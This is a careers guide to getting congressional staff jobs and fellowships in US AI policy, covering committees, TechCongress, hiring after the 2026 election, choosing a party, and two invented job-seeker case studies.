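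Searching job titles for "AI" will find almost nothing. It is better to read the full text of any advertisement that mentions technology, telecommunications, science, commerce or national security, and then look up the member's committees and bills. Job titles on committee staff can also be vague. In February 2026, MIT invited a "Policy Assistant" on a House Science subcommittee to an AI seminar for senior staff, according to a letter in the travel records of the House Committee on Ethics (2026). In an interview, applicants can ask who covers AI and whether the portfolio might change.

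### Which committees matter

Committee staff draft much of the legislation and prepare briefings, which personal staff then adapt to their own member's priorities. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a careers charity that is especially concerned about AI risk, recommends these committees:

| Committee | AI issues |
|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Research, industry standards, competition with China |
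| House Energy and Commerce | Commercial AI regulation, consumer protection |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Emerging technology, NIST, the national laboratories |
| Senate Judiciary | Deepfakes, algorithmic bias and other harms |
| House Judiciary | Mostly copyright and patents |
| Armed Services (both chambers) | Autonomous weapons, military procurement |
| Intelligence (both chambers) | Chinese AI, cyber intelligence |
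| Appropriations (both chambers) | Funding for AI research and for agencies |

The House's select committee on China also has staff who focus on technology, but it cannot send bills to the House floor.

These committees have few specialist jobs. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and only 1,170 in 2023, according to Congressional Research Service data in Lenhart (2026), *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. The sharpest fall, from 1,947 to 1,258, came in 1995, when the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich kept a campaign promise to cut committee staff by a third. The two parties divide the remaining jobs, which cover every subject from farming to tax. A committee may need only one or two people per party for AI.

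Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023, argues that the shortage makes investigations shallower and gives lobbyists more influence over bills. Her example of what a well-staffed committee can do is a House Judiciary subcommittee's 16-month investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, which gathered nearly 1.3 million documents. She wants Democrats to rebuild committee staff, but Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, didn't include that in his published priorities, so there may not be many new posts for applicants.

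People often get committee staff jobs by first working for a member who is active on AI. Outsiders sometimes get these jobs too, usually after several years of relevant work.

### Fellowships for technical people

For someone with technical skills and no Capitol Hill experience, a congressional fellowship is often the best way in. An outside organisation pays the fellow, so the office gets a specialist without spending its own budget or using a permanent post. The fellow gets experience and references, and can find out whether they like the work.

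TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists with members and committees, put 15 fellows in congressional offices in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015, according to Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Applications for January 2027 have closed. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* gives the current terms:

- **Experience:** Two to six years after a first degree for the early-career fellowship, or at least eight for the senior one. People with seven can apply for both. Graduate study counts, but internships don't.
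- **Citizenship:** Applicants must be US citizens, with an exception for people eligible for the DACA programme, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children.
- **Length:** Early-career fellows serve from January to October and senior fellows from January to December, with short optional extensions.
- **Support:** Fellows receive a stipend, up to $425 a month towards health care, and up to $4,000 for moving and first-month housing.
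- **Next round:** Applications open in summer 2027 for a January 2028 start. The last deadline was June 25, so it is worth checking the website from May.

The TechCongress fellowship application includes two essays, a technology policy memo and a resume without the applicant's name. Successful applicants spend three weeks learning how Congress works, then about three more meeting with offices and choosing a placement. TechCongress says every fellow so far has found one.

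A fellowship doesn't guarantee a permanent job. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, counting both Congress and the executive branch. At that rate, about five of the 15 fellows in the 2026 group would stay in government, and perhaps fewer in Congress.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service also runs a fellowship for people who want to work on AI and other emerging technologies in government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and its partner societies place scientists and engineers in Congress, usually people with doctorates. The partner societies set their own deadlines, many in winter, so anyone with a doctorate should check them this month.

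### Who is hiring after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than 100 new members will arrive in January. A hundred new House offices could have as many as 1,800 permanent jobs, though around half of a typical member's staff work in the district. These jobs mostly replace ones in offices that are closing, so the total number will hardly change, but more of them will be with Democrats.

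*Republicans reel from staggering losses in return to Capitol Hill* (Bullis and Green, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold more than 250 House seats. Republicans won 220 in 2024 and will now have fewer than 185. Each House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, so Republicans could lose more than 600 jobs in members' offices. They will also lose committee jobs, because the majority customarily gets about two-thirds of a House committee's staff budget. If House committees still employ about 1,170 people, roughly 400 of those jobs will pass from Republicans to Democrats.

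Hiring usually comes in three overlapping stages:

1. **November and December:** New members choose a chief of staff and a few other senior aides, and the incoming majority starts recruiting for committees.
2. **January:** New offices fill most of their remaining jobs, including junior ones.
3. **February to April:** Committees settle their budgets and fill more posts. When personal staff move to committees, they leave vacancies behind them.

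Some Democratic committee staff started recruiting early. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Job Opportunities* page, updated the day after the election, advertises for counsels and professional staff members for the new Congress. The ideal candidate has at least three years of legal or related experience. Macagnone (2026) reported in *Now hiring* that Democrats need more lawyers for investigations of the Trump administration, but that the House still had to settle committee funding and rules. For now, a lawyer with experience in investigations probably has better prospects on these committees than an engineer.

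Competition will be strong even for Democrats. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* that lawmakers and other experts see value in hiring former agency employees. Some Senate jobs will also go to aides who follow their boss from the House, as aides did with five of the six freshman senators counted by the news outlet NOTUS after the 2024 election.

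Republican applicants should prepare for a longer search, competing with people who have just lost their jobs. Roll Call's *Spring brings no relief for Dem job seekers on the Hill* (2025) found Democratic staffers still looking for work nearly five months after their party's 2024 defeat. But Republicans still have the White House, so some displaced staffers can move to agencies.

### Choosing a party for the long term

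Congressional staff nearly always stay with the party they first choose, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*. Even a donation to a candidate can limit someone's options, especially for political appointments. Someone who takes a Democratic job this winter has probably ruled out an appointment in the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029.

This advice comes from experience, and nobody seems to have counted how many staffers switch, but it fits with how much offices rely on personal contacts.

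A good test for choosing a party is whether the applicant could write a sincere letter defending the member's position on abortion, immigration or taxes, since a junior staffer may have to do that every day. It would be a mistake to choose Democrats only because they are hiring. The majority sets the agenda and has more committee jobs, but it can lose both at the next election.

Members of both parties are working on AI safety. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer have floated a bill that includes parts of Moran's proposals, and he is considering it. Irwin notes that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to President Trump. A Republican applicant who cares about those risks may find fewer interested offices, but could be especially useful in one of them.

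### Whether to wait for an AI job

People who give career advice disagree about whether to hold out for a job that includes AI. Many with Hill experience say to take any suitable first job, because it is much easier to pick up a new issue inside an office than to get hired. Staff turnover is high, so the colleague who covers AI may leave within a year or two.

80,000 Hours mostly agrees, and says that early in a career, contacts and knowledge of how policy works usually matter more than the subject someone works on. But it advises people to look for AI-focused work sooner if they expect the most important decisions on AI to be made within three to five years. They could apply for fellowships, for example, or choose a short master's degree over a doctorate.

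Recent graduates have more reason to take the first suitable job, because they have little specialist knowledge that would go unused and entry-level jobs in any office rarely involve much AI policy. An experienced engineer can be more selective, but should still consider a legislative job that doesn't cover AI if the member sits on a relevant committee and the office is willing to let them help with technology bills. A job in scheduling or communications would be a much slower route, because it is hard to move from those jobs into policy. In any job, a supportive boss may matter more than the exact issues assigned.

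### Invented case 1: a machine-learning engineer

Nadia is 28 and has worked as a machine-learning engineer in Seattle for five years. She is a US citizen and a Democrat, grew up in San Diego and has never worked in politics. She wants a legislative assistant job that covers AI and will keep her current job while she looks.

**Target offices.** Nadia starts with Jacobs, who represents part of San Diego, and Beyer, because both already work on AI. She adds new Democrats from California and Washington State, and Democrats on the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. She can use SkillsUSA's *Committees for the 119th Congress* (2026) to start finding members, but she will have to check again when the new assignments come out in January. She is unlikely to get the House Judiciary job because she has no legal or investigative experience.

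**Channels.** She joins the House Democrats' resume bank and the Democratic bank for new members, follows both chambers' bulletins, and checks committee websites once a week. She also rewrites her resume for readers who don't know the field:

> **Before:** Built evaluation pipelines for fine-tuned transformer models.
>
> **After:** Tested AI systems for dangerous errors before release and explained the results to executives and lawyers.

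Her writing sample is a one-page memo on whether AI companies should have to report security breaches. It covers industry's likely objections and ends with a recommendation, which she practises explaining aloud in two minutes.

**Contacts.** Nadia first approaches former TechCongress fellows who were engineers, then alumni of her university who work for Democrats. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informational interviews are not unusual for someone entering a new part of Washington. If she does two or three a week, she could finish by early March.

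If Nadia has had no interviews by the end of March, she will prepare to apply to TechCongress as a fallback. She will have about five and a half years' experience by the summer, which fits the early-career fellowship. Fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, so she should ask early about any shares she holds in her employer. Meanwhile, she can look for AI policy work at a think tank or a federal agency.

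Nadia should also decide now whether she can afford the change. Barragán's office offered $65,000 to $75,000 for a similar job, which is probably far less than she earns.

### Invented case 2: a recent graduate

Caleb is 22 and graduated in May with a degree in political science. He is a Republican from East Texas, where he lives with his parents, works weekends in a restaurant and has volunteered on a local campaign. He would like to work on AI eventually, but is looking for any job as a staff assistant or legislative correspondent.

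**Target offices.** Caleb applies first to Texas Republicans, including Moran, whose district is in East Texas. Moran's AI fellowship probably requires more expertise than Caleb has, but an internship or a junior job in the same office would suit him. He also applies to new Republican members from other states, because there are too few openings for him to apply only to Texans.

He uses House GOP Jobs, the Republican Study Committee's bank and the Republican bank for new members. He also checks the Senate bulletin each morning and the House bulletin when it arrives, and applies to openings the same day if he can.

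**Contacts.** Caleb first asks the campaign's manager, who has seen him work, for introductions and a reference. He then contacts alumni of his university who have junior jobs with Republicans, and staff in nearby district offices. In interviews, he talks about dealing with angry customers at the restaurant, since a staff assistant spends much of the day with the public.

Nadia and Caleb might divide their weeks like this:

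| Weekly task | Nadia | Caleb |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emails, calls and meetings | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Applications | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Writing samples and reading about bills | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Checking for vacancies | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **11 hours** | **20 hours** |

**Fallback.** Because so many experienced Republicans are looking for work, Caleb also applies now for paid spring and summer internships, including some in district offices. He applies to conservative think tanks too. HillFaith reported that Matthew Margo, a 2026 finance graduate, went from an internship at a Heritage Foundation technology centre to a technology policy fellowship with Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee. Caleb can't count on the same outcome, but a think tank internship would give him a writing sample on technology and a supervisor with Republican contacts.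 TechCongress could become an option after two years of full-time work in technology or technology policy, but only if he also learns how the technology works.
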